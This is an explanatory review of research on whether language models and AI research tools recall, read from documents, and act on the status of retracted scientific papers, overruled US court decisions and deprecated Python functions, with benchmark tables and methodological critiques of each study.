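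The team retested seven of the chatbots three months later, with the original prompt and a shorter one, and got different answers. Retraction Watch reports that in July some chatbots no longer sorted every paper into retracted or not retracted, as they had in April. Instead, they described some papers as "worth double-checking" or probably retracted. Metze considers such hedging useless to someone checking a reference list. But it could reflect real uncertainty, since "possibly" is a reasonable answer when a model only weakly associates a paper with a retraction. The change over time is also hard to interpret, because chatbots' word choices are partly random, developers update the chatbots, and the web pages they find change.

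*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Hammer, 2026) reports a similar test of nine free AI tools, run between June and September 2025. The test covered the ten most cited retracted papers and five of the most recently retracted. The questions included "Is the article 'TITLE' published by 'AUTHORS' retracted?" and a request for the reason. These questions avoid the problem with Thelwall's prompt because they supply no abstract. Most of the tools gave wrong or incomplete answers about the papers' status. The graders counted vague phrases such as "heavily criticized" as wrong.

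The main score counted the papers for which a tool answered all five questions correctly, though three of the five questions did not ask about retraction. ChatGPT 5 did best, with 8 of the 15 papers, followed by Claude with 7. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, three tools built for finding research, never got all five right. Hammer suggests that these tools may rely on their own databases, which seldom add new retractions. If so, their failures reflect gaps in the databases and are weak evidence about the language models that use them.

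Hammer's study also has no false-alarm rate for the direct questions, because the researchers did not ask about the status of the unretracted papers they later added as controls. A tool that answered "yes" every time would have scored full marks for recognising retractions. Asking why a paper "is retracted" also reveals its status, so a correct reply can show knowledge of the grounds for retraction but not of the status.

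### Overruled cases

Questions that take a status for granted have been used for longer in law. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested four models without web search: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. The models were given the names and citations of 279 decisions that the US Supreme Court had explicitly overruled, and were asked for the year each was overruled. Only the exact year counted as correct. Declining to answer did not count as an error, but the models rarely declined.

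They then asked the same question about 1,000 Supreme Court cases that had never been overruled. A model was correct if it did not give a year. For the overruled cases, they asked the question both on its own and after three worked examples. The table gives the error rates.

| Model | Overruled cases, question alone | Overruled cases, after examples | Cases never overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 72.5% | 53.1% |
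| GPT-3.5 | 91.9% | 97.6% | 82.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 85.8% | 87.0% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 97.2% | 98.4% | 2.7% |

Dahl and colleagues found that Llama 2 rejected almost any premise, true or false. In a companion test about dissenting opinions, it often denied that real cases or judges existed. This tendency probably explains why it had by far the lowest error rate on cases never overruled, where the premise was false, but a high error rate where the premise was true.

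PaLM 2, by contrast, gave an overruling year for all 1,000 cases. It was right for about 14% of the cases that the Court had overruled, whereas picking at random from the 50 years after each decision would be right at most 2% of the time. PaLM 2 had therefore probably stored some overruling dates, or at least some links between old cases and the later ones that displaced them. But this information did not help it distinguish overruled cases from those that were still good law.

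The first task is also stricter than a test of status needs to be. A lawyer who knows that the Court overruled a case in the 1960s, but not in which year, knows the case's status and would still fail the task. The error rates for overruled cases therefore do not measure the share of overrulings that the models had not learned. Asking "Is this case still good law?" about both groups would have tested knowledge of status more directly.

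Models might also infer that a decision was overruled by comparing it with the later one. Dahl and colleagues tested a related skill by giving models the names and citations of 5,000 pairs of cases and asking whether the later decision agreed with the earlier one. The correct answers came from labels in the citator Shepard's. The models' error rates were between 45% and 50%, and guessing would give 50%. These models could therefore seldom have inferred from memory that one decision contradicted another.

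As with retractions, the models made fewer errors about prominent cases, which the researchers identified from the network of citations between decisions. This held across all the Supreme Court tasks. For every model except Llama 2, the improvement was steepest for roughly the most prominent tenth of cases. The models did worst on the Court's oldest and newest decisions.

A model can give the same wrong answer each time it is asked. Dahl and colleagues put each question to the models ten more times, with some randomness in the models' choice of words, and used the share of matching answers as a measure of confidence. When asked for the year a case was overruled, after being shown examples, GPT-3.5 was right about 2% of the time, but its confidence exceeded its accuracy by an average of 68 percentage points because it kept repeating the same wrong years. Stable answers are therefore not a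 reason to believe that a model remembers a status, although unstable ones, like those of the chatbots in the Boldt study, are a reason to doubt it.

All four models date from 2023, and their rates are not estimates for current models. Later legal tests have measured related abilities. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, concludes that free and low-cost models are probably not hallucinating less in legal contexts. That project is about checking citations, and a genuine citation may still lead to an overruled case. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) tests models on changing legal standards and breaks down its results by the type of relationship between legal texts, but the breakdown covers what it calls grounding and confidence, not recall.

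### How a model can store a status and still answer no

A yes-or-no answer discards much of what a model has computed. A model that always chooses the most probable next token outputs "yes" only when "yes" is more probable than "no". Journals retract only a small share of papers, so a model that matches the frequencies in its training text will start with a much higher probability for "no". A weak memory of a retraction might raise the probability of "yes" many times over and still leave "no" more probable.

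Suppose a model gives "yes" probabilities of 30% and 20% for two retracted papers, and 5% and 1% for two papers in good standing. It answers "no" all four times, so its hit rate is zero. But its probabilities separate the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 100%, because both retracted papers rank above both of the others.

Researchers can look for such differences in open-weight models like Thelwall's, because anyone who runs the model can read its probabilities. If a model reasons at length before answering, they could ask it the same question many times and count the "yes" answers. Either method would still need control papers of similar fame, since a paper's notoriety could raise the probability of a "yes" just as it can lead to a "yes" in a single answer.

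A model may also have learned of a retraction but fail to recall it when asked, as Thelwall suggests. News stories about a retraction usually name the scientist and describe the finding in everyday words, so a model trained on them might connect the retraction with those details and not with the paper's title. Asking about each paper by title, by author and by finding would show how much the answer depends on how the paper is identified.

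None of these refinements would show that a model encodes status separately from truth, because a model could answer every question correctly by storing "retracted" as one more fact about a discredited result. Wrong answers don't prove that the status is missing, either. All three of Thelwall's models failed to recognise the same 125 retracted papers, but we can't tell from their answers alone how many of those retractions they had stored.

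## Whether models can read a status from a document

A model that cannot recall a status may still be able to read it in a document the user supplies. Researchers have tested this with inputs from a single sentence to court opinions of more than 100,000 words, and with commercial tools that fetch the documents themselves.

### A sentence or a label

One of the easiest tests comes from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests that Guha and colleagues released in 2023. A model reads a sentence from a court opinion and answers whether the sentence overrules an earlier decision. The roughly 2,400 sentences come from an older dataset, which *When Does Pretraining Help?* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2021) used to test much smaller models. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, reached an F1 score of 0.96. F1 accounts for both misses and false alarms, and a perfect score is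 1. A version of BERT trained on legal text reached 0.97, and a simpler network reached 0.91.

Those scores are out of date, but they show how little the task requires. Judges usually overrule in stock phrases such as "we overrule" or "we disapprove", so a program that searched for these phrases would also do well. The task doesn't require the model to identify which decision was overruled, so a model can pass without linking the status to a particular decision.

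The models usually recognised a retraction when the paper's title began with "RETRACTED:". Three of the MDPI papers that Thelwall had collected as examples in good standing turned out to have this prefix. Given the full text, the three open-weight models recognised the retraction in eight of nine trials. In the ninth, DeepSeek found "no indication" of a retraction in the title and abstract, despite the prefix. Given only the titles and abstracts, GPT OSS and Gemma recognised all three retractions, and DeepSeek returned no answer.

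Nearly the same prompt had produced a correct "yes" only 15% of the time for the famous retracted papers, which had no such label. The label therefore seems to make a large difference, although three papers are a very small sample. Searching for the word "retracted" would have worked just as well on those three. A harder test would include papers in good standing that mention another paper's retraction.

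### Finding the overruled case in a full opinion

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested models on 236 pairs of overruling and overruled cases, drawn from an official list of US Supreme Court decisions that a majority of the Court had explicitly overruled. For each pair, they gave the models the full text of the overruling case, including any concurring and dissenting opinions. These texts ran from 705 to 116,455 words, with a median of 17,607.

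The models had three tasks:

- *Naming.* Which case or cases did this decision overrule?
- *Confirming.* Did this decision overrule the named earlier case? The model could answer "true", "false" or "unknown", and the correct answer was always "true".
- *Rejecting the reverse.* Did the earlier case overrule this decision? The options were the same, and the correct answer was always "false", because a court cannot overrule a decision that does not yet exist.

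Another model, GPT-4o, graded the naming task. Human experts also graded a tenth of the answers, and GPT-4o's grades matched theirs 98% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Naming | Confirming | Rejecting the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 42.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5% | 6.4% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8% | 11.9% | 92.0% |
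| Qwen3 235B | 2.1% | 1.3% | 97.5% |

Some of the naming errors were partly correct. *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled two decisions, and a model that named only one of them got no credit. In other errors, models named a case that the opinion discussed but did not overrule. A few answers named cases that were not in the document. Asked what *Garland v. Washington* (1914) had overruled, Gemini Flash-Lite named *Miles v. Graham*, which was decided in 1925.

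All five models date from 2025, so the scores do not describe the best models of 2026.

### Reading, dates or a habit of saying no

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on "shallow logical heuristics" instead of legal comprehension. They point out that the models often failed to confirm real overrulings but nearly always rejected impossible ones, which they could do just by comparing the years of the two cases.

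But a model that answered "false" to every question would score 0% on confirming and 100% on rejecting the reverse without comparing any dates. Qwen3's scores are close to that pattern, so the fixed answers make it hard to tell whether the model understands chronology or just tends to answer "false".

Such a habit cannot explain the results of the two strongest models, whose answers changed with the direction of the question:

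| Model and question | "True" | "False" | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, confirming | 178 | 55 | 3 |
| GPT-5, rejecting the reverse | 0 | 236 | 0 |
| Gemini Pro, confirming | 100 | 5 | 131 |
| Gemini Pro, rejecting the reverse | 0 | 236 | 0 |

A tendency to answer "false" could still explain some of GPT-5's 55 errors. It doesn't explain Gemini Pro's score well, because Gemini Pro wrongly denied only five real overrulings and lost most of its marks by answering "unknown". If we exclude each model's "unknown" answers, Gemini Pro was right on 100 of 105 questions (95%) and GPT-5 on 178 of 233 (76%), which reverses their order and puts Gemini Pro ahead.

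Gemini Pro also appears, from its naming scores, to have often found an overruling that it did not confirm. It named the overruled cases correctly for 173 pairs but confirmed only 100, so for at least 73 pairs it could produce the name on its own but did not answer "true" when the question supplied it. The same was true of Gemini Flash for at least 64 pairs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that most of the models have too high a threshold for certainty, which is a different fault from failing to understand the opinion.

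The scores near zero are also probably poor measures of comprehension. Guessing at random among three answers would be right about a third of the time, but Qwen3 confirmed only 3 of the 236 overrulings. Qwen3 was also among the top three models on LongBench v2, a test of long-document reading, when Zhang and colleagues chose it. A model that understood the text adequately could still score this low if it often abstained or had trouble with the required answer format.

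A model could also succeed at these tasks without reading the documents. The question gives the year of each case, so a model that assumed the later case had overruled the earlier one would score 100% both on confirming true pairs and on rejecting reversed ones. GPT-5 and Gemini Pro evidently did not follow this rule, since they did not confirm every pair. To test reading properly, researchers would need to add later decisions that discuss an earlier case and leave it standing. Zhang and colleagues' set has no such pairs because they excluded decisions that merely limited or distinguished a precedent.

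A model might also answer from its training data. *Payne* is well known, and a model could name at least one of the decisions it overruled without being given the document. Asking the same questions without supplying the opinions would show how much the answers depend on the text.

GPT-5 did worse on older cases. It named the overruled decisions correctly for 82% of the 154 pairs since 1954, 54% of the 65 pairs from 1882 to 1953, and 35% of the 17 earlier pairs. The last figure is only 6 of 17, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17% to 59%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to archaic language and to training text that is mostly modern. Memory may be another reason, since models also recall old cases poorly when they have no document to read, as Dahl and colleagues found with overruling years. Gemini Pro scored 75%, 72% and 65% for the same periods, a decline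 small enough to be chance, so at least one model can often identify overruled decisions in old legal prose.

### Search assistants and retracted papers

In practice, a tool often finds the document. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the tool searches an index, selects documents or passages, and gives them to a language model with the user's question. The model then writes an answer with citations.

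In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, the librarian Aaron Tay compared such tools on two papers from 2020. The first, about mentorship in science, drew wide criticism before *Nature Communications* retracted it. The second paper's retraction in 2021 went almost unnoticed, and no other journal article mentioned it. Tay turned the title of the mentorship paper into a question so that the tools would retrieve it, and tried similar searches for the other paper.

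| Tool | Widely discussed retraction | Little-noticed retraction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Gemini "deep research" modes | Flagged | Flagged |
| Ai2 Scholar QA | Flagged | Summarised without warning |
| Elicit | Flagged | Did not find the paper |
| Undermind | Summarised without warning | Flagged |
| Primo Research Assistant | Summarised without warning | Summarised without warning |
| Scite assistant and SciSpace | Summarised without warning | Very hard to retrieve |

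Undermind and Ai2 Scholar QA gave opposite results on the two papers, which Tay attributes to the text available to each tool. Undermind gave a warning when its record of the paper had "RETRACTED" in the title. Ai2 Scholar QA seemed to rely on what later articles said about a paper, and those articles didn't mention the little-noticed retraction. Relying on later articles will often fail, because only about one in twenty later citations of a retracted paper acknowledges the retraction. The deep research modes search the open web, where they found a Retraction Watch post.

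Two papers are too few to rank the tools, and a tool's answer can change when the question is repeated. Hammer and colleagues asked nine tools each question twice, and the second answer got a different grade from the first on 3% of questions for ChatGPT 4 and 25% for Consensus.

*MIT Technology Review* reported a larger test in September 2025, in an article copied in the AI Incident Database. Of 21 retracted papers, Consensus cited 18 in its answers, Ai2 Scholar QA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without noting the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources. When the journalists repeated the test in August, Consensus cited only five of the papers. The improvement probably came from changes to the index that kept retracted papers from reaching the model, so it is weak evidence about whether the model can read a retraction status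 from a document.

### Where the warning disappears

A warning has to survive three steps to reach the user. Let *a* be the chance that the tool's index records the status, *b* the chance that the text passed to the model then includes it, and *c* the chance that the model mentions it once it is there. If the model has no other source for the status, the chance of a warning is

*P*(warning) = *a* × *b* × *c*.

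Suppose that *a* is 80%, *b* is 50% and *c* is 90%. The user then sees a warning only 36% of the time, even though the model reports 90% of the statuses it receives. Only *c* measures reading, but most tests of commercial tools measure the product of all three. Hammer and colleagues say they cannot tell whether retrieval or reasoning caused the errors they found.

*Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation*, from the library of the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre, describes a test that comes closer to separating the steps. It looked at how three tools handled a breast cancer paper that its journal retracted on 12 May 2025. SciSpace had apparently stored a copy from before the retraction, with no watermark or notice. When asked whether the journal had retracted the paper, its chat assistant answered, "Sorry, this is not discussed in the paper," which was accurate for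 the outdated copy. Consensus showed no warning either, but it linked to the publisher's page, which had one. Elicit had an up-to-date copy with "RETRACTED" throughout the text, but its summary did not mention the retraction.

Elicit's error came after the index, but could have arisen at either of the remaining steps. Tools often pass on only an excerpt of a document, and a passage from the results section may not include a label that appears in the title or page margin. A watermark can also be lost when software converts a PDF into plain text.

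Tay's experiments with uploaded files suggest that models sometimes receive the label and fail to mention it. Tay gave several tools a PDF with "RETRACTED" in bold across the page and asked for a summary. Google's NotebookLM, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all summarised it without a warning. Tay notes that the tools often don't mention the stamp unless the user asks whether the paper is retracted. o3 could have answered that question by searching the web, but NotebookLM works only from the files it receives. If NotebookLM answers correctly when asked, the stamp must have been included in the converted text, and the model must have left it out of the summary.

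### Overruled law in legal research tools

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three commercial research tools on 202 legal questions in spring 2024: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. By that standard, the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. Each tool lists the documents it retrieved, so the researchers could often compare an answer with its sources.

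In one example, Lexis+ AI described a rule from *Arturo D.* on searching cars without a warrant as good law. It cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overruled *Arturo D.*, as support. A search based on similar wording can easily lead to this mistake, because a court usually describes the old rule before rejecting it. The overruling opinion can therefore match a question about the old rule very closely, and an excerpt may end before the court changes the law.

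Ask Practical Law AI wrote that courts judge abortion restrictions by whether they impose an "undue burden". That standard came from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. All three articles the tool cited discussed the reversal, and one had "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title. Lexis+ AI made the same legal error, but it cited a later case that described the *Casey* standard and that no court had overturned. A label on that case would not have helped, because the overruled decision was *Casey*. Meta-analyses that include retracted trials create the same problem in medicine.

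In several answers, Westlaw's tool stated a rule from an overruled or reversed case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool writes its statements first, then adds citations, omitting any case with a red flag in KeyCite, Westlaw's citator. If so, the tool applied the case's status only to its citations, which left the invalid rule in the answer with no case for the reader to check.

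Westlaw's tool also made up a change of status, writing that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on a question of federal law. No state court has that power, and the Nebraska court had not cited the decision. A model that applied the condition on court rank in Di Florio and colleagues' definition of overruling would have rejected the claim from the ranks of the two courts alone.

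The tools sometimes got status right. One question relied on a version of the False Claims Act that Congress had since amended. Lexis+ AI flagged the mistake and cited the current section.

These examples do not give a rate for errors about overruled law. Magesh and colleagues identified "inapplicable authority" as a cause of 38% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers, 34% of Ask Practical Law AI's and 23% of Westlaw's. But that category also covers sources from the wrong court or jurisdiction or about the wrong statute, so overruled cases probably account for only part of it. The researchers also could not see exactly which passages each model received, so they could not always tell whether a model had been given a bad excerpt or had misread a good one.

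The products have changed since 2024, and an April 2026 commentary, beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?*, advises caution about the study for that reason. It also describes a federal appeals court ruling from the same month about errors in a brief that a lawyer prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw tool.

### Reading a label without storing a status

A model can read a status label in a document without having stored the item's status in its weights. Suppose a user invents a paper, puts "RETRACTED:" before its title and asks whether the journal has withdrawn it. A model that answers yes has read the label correctly, but its weights cannot contain the status of an invented paper.

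To read a status from a document, a model needs some general knowledge, such as what "retracted" means and which item a title prefix applies to. Follow-up questions could test how well it understands retraction. The correct answers are that authors should not cite the paper as support, that the journal made the decision, and that the finding might still be true. A model that merely repeats the label might get these wrong, for example by treating "retracted" as another word for "false".

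Researchers could measure reading and memory separately by adding the prefix to half of a set of retracted papers and half of a set of equally well-known papers in good standing. If a model only read labels, its answers would follow the prefix regardless of a paper's actual status. If it had also learned about retractions in training, it would call retracted papers retracted more often than papers in good standing with the same label. It might also reject a false label on a paper in good standing. Thelwall's results provide only part of this comparison, because the labelled and unlabelled papers differed in fame and no paper had a false label.

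Developers can also give the task to ordinary code instead of the model. Tay recommends that tools extract a paper's DOI, look it up in the Retraction Watch database and mark any retracted citation. In the later review *What a year of testing & thinking about AI academic search taught me*, Tay argues more generally that such checks against independent sources make most of the risk of fabrication manageable. A tool built this way could warn users about every retraction in the database, even if its language model had never learned of any of them.

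## Whether status changes answers and code when nobody asks

A physicist who knows that *Nature* retracted the lutetium hydride paper will leave it out of a review without being told to. Researchers test whether models also act on status without being asked, which is the third sense of "represents status". They give a model another task, such as grading a paper or finishing a program, and check whether an item's status affects the result.

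### Grading retracted papers

Thelwall and colleagues had ChatGPT 4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, grade 217 papers that had drawn wide attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media. Of the 219 papers first selected, 144 had retraction notices, 26 had been retracted and replaced, and 9 had been withdrawn. Most of the others had corrections, expressions of concern or criticism on the website PubPeer.

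Each prompt contained a paper's title and abstract and the grading guidelines of the Research Excellence Framework, a British exercise that scores research from one star to four ("world leading"). The researchers submitted every paper 30 times and averaged the scores. They then searched the 6,510 resulting reports for strings such as "retract", "violation" and "error", and read the matches. No report mentioned a retraction, a correction or an ethical problem, and 73% of the papers averaged between three and four stars. The model's knowledge cutoff explains little of this, because only eight papers (4%) were first seriously criticized after it.

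The model may not have mentioned the retractions because it had not learned of them, or because it had learned of them but did not use them. Thelwall later found that other models seldom report these retractions even when asked directly, so missing knowledge probably explains much of the omission.

The scores are harder to interpret than the reports' failure to mention retraction. Thelwall and colleagues did not grade a matched set of equally famous papers in good standing, so their results can't show whether retraction lowered the average slightly, such as by a quarter of a star. Retraction may have lowered the scores of the 27 papers that received less than 2.5 stars, but the reports attributed the low grades to ordinary problems, such as weak methods or a lack of novelty. For five of these papers, the reports mentioned that the topic was controversial.

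Two of the 219 abstracts turned out to be retraction notices, so the prompt revealed the status of those papers. They averaged 1.01 and 1.13 stars, and the researchers excluded them from the final set. The low scores suggest that the model responds to a retraction it can read, although a notice also contains no research that could earn a high score.

### Asking whether retracted claims are true

In a second experiment, Thelwall and colleagues took one main claim from each of 61 retracted papers. The shortest was "Green coffee extract reduces obesity." They asked the same model "Is the following statement true?" ten times for each claim and told it to act as an expert at checking academic statements. The prompt did not mention the paper or its retraction.

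Of the 610 answers, 267 (44%) called the claim true or probably true, 58 (10%) called it consistent with research, 79 (13%) called it partly true and 67 (11%) called it controversial or uncertain. The remaining 139 (23%) called it not established, not supported or false, and only seven said outright that it was false. For 12 of the 61 claims, all ten answers were "true".

A model that answers "true" to a claim from a retracted paper may still be correct. The researchers left out papers retracted only for duplicate publication or ethical violations, so most of the retractions did weaken the evidence for the claim. But a retraction removes only one source of support, and other studies may still support the same conclusion. One of the claims was that lawns left unmown in May attract more pollinators and more kinds of them, which could easily be true despite the retraction. Even with a complete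 record of retractions, a model's answer to such a claim would have to depend on the remaining evidence.

Thelwall and colleagues identified one demonstrably false claim, that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known species of cheetah. The species was based on a single fossil that turned out to be a forgery, and the journal retracted the paper in 2012. ChatGPT still reported the claim as true. Even this error is more about truth than status, because a model that knew about the forgery but not the retraction could have answered correctly.

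The model's sceptical answers are just as ambiguous. It consistently questioned five claims, three of them about Covid-19 and ivermectin, face masks or vaccination. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that it had either been trained on a great deal of text about these topics or had safeguards for them. Either would make its answers on these topics cautious, whether or not a journal had retracted the paper. A fairer test of whether retraction affects the answers would compare them with answers about claims that come from unretracted papers and have equally strong support elsewhere.

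### People miss retractions too

Scientists often overlook retractions too, and only about one in twenty citations made after a retraction acknowledges it. A person given the same titles and abstracts, and unable to look anything up, would probably miss many of the retractions. Thelwall and colleagues did not test human graders, so their results do not show that the model did worse than a person would.

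The comparison with people has limits, though. Someone who opens a retracted article's web page today will typically see a clear notice, but the model received text without the notice. These retractions were also among the most publicised in science, so a well-read person would be most likely to remember them. And a model that doesn't use a paper's status hasn't shown that it has learned that status, even if people don't use it either.

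### Old code brings out old functions

Programming allows a cleaner test, because a deprecated function still works and its replacement has a different name. Wang and colleagues collected 145 pairs of deprecated functions and replacements from eight Python libraries. They found real programs that called one function or the other, cut each program off just before the call, and had seven models write the next line. This produced 28,125 prompts, 9,022 from code that used the deprecated function and 19,103 from code that used the replacement.

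Most completions used neither function. The table shows how often each model chose the deprecated one when it used either.

| Model | Completions using either function | Deprecated, after old code | Deprecated, after updated code | Deprecated, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 350M | 11.0% | 77.7% | 9.0% | 24.9% |
| CodeGen 2B | 18.8% | 89.6% | 11.3% | 32.6% |
| CodeGen 6B | 22.7% | 90.0% | 11.1% | 34.2% |
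| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 11.0% | 69.7% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 9.3% | 79.4% | 17.0% | 34.4% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 23.4% | 86.9% | 12.1% | 34.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 13.2% | 85.7% | 17.8% | 37.4% |

These models are now several generations old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. The overall rates also depend on the mix of prompts. With equal numbers of old and updated prompts, GPT-3.5's would have been about 49% instead of 37.4%.

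The models' choices varied far more with the surrounding code than from model to model. The models chose the deprecated function 70% to 90% of the time after old code and 9% to 18% of the time after updated code. Wang and colleagues also found that, on average, the six open models assigned the deprecated function a higher probability than its replacement after old code and a lower one after updated code.

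A model could produce this pattern without representing deprecation. Programs that call an old function tend to share other features, such as variable names and neighbouring calls. Wang and colleagues compared the names in the old and updated code for each pair of functions and found an average overlap of only 27%. A model that had learned which names occur together would match each program's style, using the old function in old-looking code.

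However, the old function is sometimes the right choice. A project that depends on an old version of a library may not be able to call the replacement, so a careful programmer would keep using the old function. Wang and colleagues also sorted the programs by the function they called, not by date, so some of the "old" code may be recent code by programmers who had not switched to the replacement. The experiment therefore shows that the models followed the surrounding code, but not whether they were only imitating it or had inferred that the project used an old version of the library.

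The results by library give some support to the habit explanation. If models relied on cues in the surrounding code, they should use deprecated functions more often where old and updated code look alike. The table gives the range of these rates across the seven models.

| Library | Deprecated use | Overlap between old and updated code | Share of prompts from old code |
|---|---|---|---|
| seaborn | 20–60% | 5% | 40% |
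| NumPy | under 20% | 6% | 16% |
| scikit-learn | under 20% | 6% | 45% |
| TensorFlow | under 25% | 8% | 24% |
| SciPy | 30–50% | 9% | 14% |
| PyTorch | 50–70% | 13% | 42% |
| Pandas | 30–80% | 19% | 50% |
| Transformers | 40–100% | 67% | 61% |

Deprecated use generally rises with the overlap, with seaborn as the main exception. Part of the pattern may arise because some libraries had more prompts from old code (last column), which would raise their rates anyway. But that cannot explain scikit-learn, where the rate was below 20% even though nearly half the prompts came from old code.

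### Forcing the new name or asking for it

Wang and colleagues tried two ways to correct these completions. Both start with a program that checks the model's output for deprecated functions, using the list of 145 pairs. In the first, the program deletes the deprecated function's name and everything after it, inserts the replacement, and has the model finish the line. In the second, the program adds a comment with an instruction to use the replacement, and the model writes the line again.

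They tested both fixes on updated code where the model had chosen the deprecated function. Forcing the new name fixed 85% to almost 100% of these completions in the six open models, but it could not be used on GPT-3.5 because outsiders could not control its decoding. The comment fixed 26% to 97% across all seven models. Among the three CodeGen models, the comment fixed more completions as model size increased, from 26% to 66% to 77%, while forcing the name fixed fewer, from 92% down to 85%.

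Forcing the name requires no understanding from the model, because the program has already chosen it. This still failed at times because the model added to the name. After the program wrote `tf.saved_model.load`, for example, CodeGen 2B continued with `_meta_graph_def`, which made the function call wrong. The comment works only if the model follows it instead of producing the more familiar continuation. DeepSeek-Coder has only 1.3 billion weights, but its developers had trained it to follow instructions, and the comment fixed 93.5% of its completions. The gap between the two repairs seems to depend largely on how well a model follows instructions. The gap is weak evidence about what the model had learned about deprecation, since the status came from the researchers' list in both cases.

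Naming the replacement function is also easier than using it correctly. When given the comment, GPT-3.5 switched to the replacement in 97% of cases, but its line of code exactly matched the programmer's in only 20.5%.

*When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later found a similar gap. The researchers told 11 older models about 270 library changes, 45 of them deprecations or removals, that postdated most of the models' training. Given a short description of the change, the models adopted it in 75% of their programs, and about 43% of those programs ran. Adding the function's full documentation raised the share that ran to 66%. When a model failed to adopt a change, it used the old function in only 16% of cases. More often, it left out the function it was supposed to demonstrate.

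Both repairs leave the model unchanged, but *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) describes attempts to remove deprecated functions from a model's weights.

### A replacement that became deprecated

The list of pairs treats each function as either old or new, but some functions have been both. PyTorch's `torch.lstsq()`, which finds the best approximate solution to a set of equations, replaced `torch.gels()` in August 2019 and was replaced by `torch.linalg.lstsq()` in June 2021.

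Suppose a model completing a program written in 2022 suggests `torch.lstsq()`. The suggestion is correct when scored against the first pair of names, where `torch.lstsq()` replaces `torch.gels()`, but wrong when scored against the second, where `torch.lstsq()` is the deprecated function. A model that had learned only the first replacement would replace one deprecated call with another.

Calling `torch.lstsq()` was good practice in May 2021 but discouraged by July, because PyTorch 1.9 had deprecated it. The function did the same job in both months, so a model needs to connect its status with a date or a version to get it right. A direct test would keep the surrounding code the same and change only the stated PyTorch version from 1.8 to 1.9. If the model switched from `torch.lstsq()` to `torch.linalg.lstsq()`, the style of the code could not be the reason.

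### Telling newer models the version

Several benchmarks test whether models can write code for a particular version of a library. The best models tested on *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) solved about half of its problems, according to Ashik and colleagues. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, covering 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. It compares functions that stayed the same in every version with functions that maintainers added, removed or changed. The models had to choose functions, supply their arguments and recall their exact signatures, without tools or extended reasoning. The table gives average scores.

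| Model | Unchanged functions | Changed functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 |

All five models did worse on functions that had changed, and the gap was widest for the most recent versions. Three models scored higher on PyTorch when allowed to reason at length, but the gap still widened with newer versions.

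In one task, the models filled in a missing function call, given either the code alone, the code and a description of what the function does, or both of these and the library's version. The description raised scores by 10 to 20 points over the code alone, but the version added almost nothing. For PyTorch functions that had changed, adding the version moved GPT-5.5 from 89.0% to 90.4% and Sonnet 4.6 from 77.2% to 77.1%. Cipollone and colleagues conclude that current models are largely "version-oblivious".

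That conclusion may be too strong for the choice of function. When the models were wrong, they usually named either a different function that existed in the stated version or one that had never existed in any version. They rarely named a function that existed only in other versions. GPT-5.5 did so in about 1% of answers or fewer, so there may have been few such errors for the version number to correct. Cipollone and colleagues explain that models fall back on common functions that work in most versions. Confusion between versions was clearer when the models had to list all of a function's parameters. Typically, 6% to 14% of the parameters they gave belonged to a different version.

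These scores are also only indirect evidence about deprecation. The changed functions include new ones and ones with new parameters, so a model can lose points just because it has seen little code that uses a recent feature. The researchers counted a function as deprecated if it disappeared from the documentation, whether or not the maintainers had announced anything.

### Code that works but uses a deprecated function

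Many coding benchmarks run a model's program to see whether it gives the right result. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) does this with both old and new versions of each library. This detects calls to functions that maintainers have removed or changed, but not calls to functions that are only deprecated, because the program still runs.

In *Environment-Aware Code Generation*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) selected 82 tasks in which a program could use either a current function or a deprecated one that still worked, and scored the programs in two ways. The lenient score accepted any program that passed the tests, and the strict score accepted only those that also avoided deprecated functions. The difference between the scores therefore isolates status, because it counts only programs that passed the tests but used deprecated functions.

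The main model was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, released in 2024. When it wrote programs from scratch, 25 passed the tests, and 18 of those avoided deprecated functions. When it adapted existing programs to a different set of library versions, 53 passed, but only 35 of those avoided deprecated functions. About a third of its working adaptations therefore used functions the maintainers had advised against. Existing code may have led the model to use old functions, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

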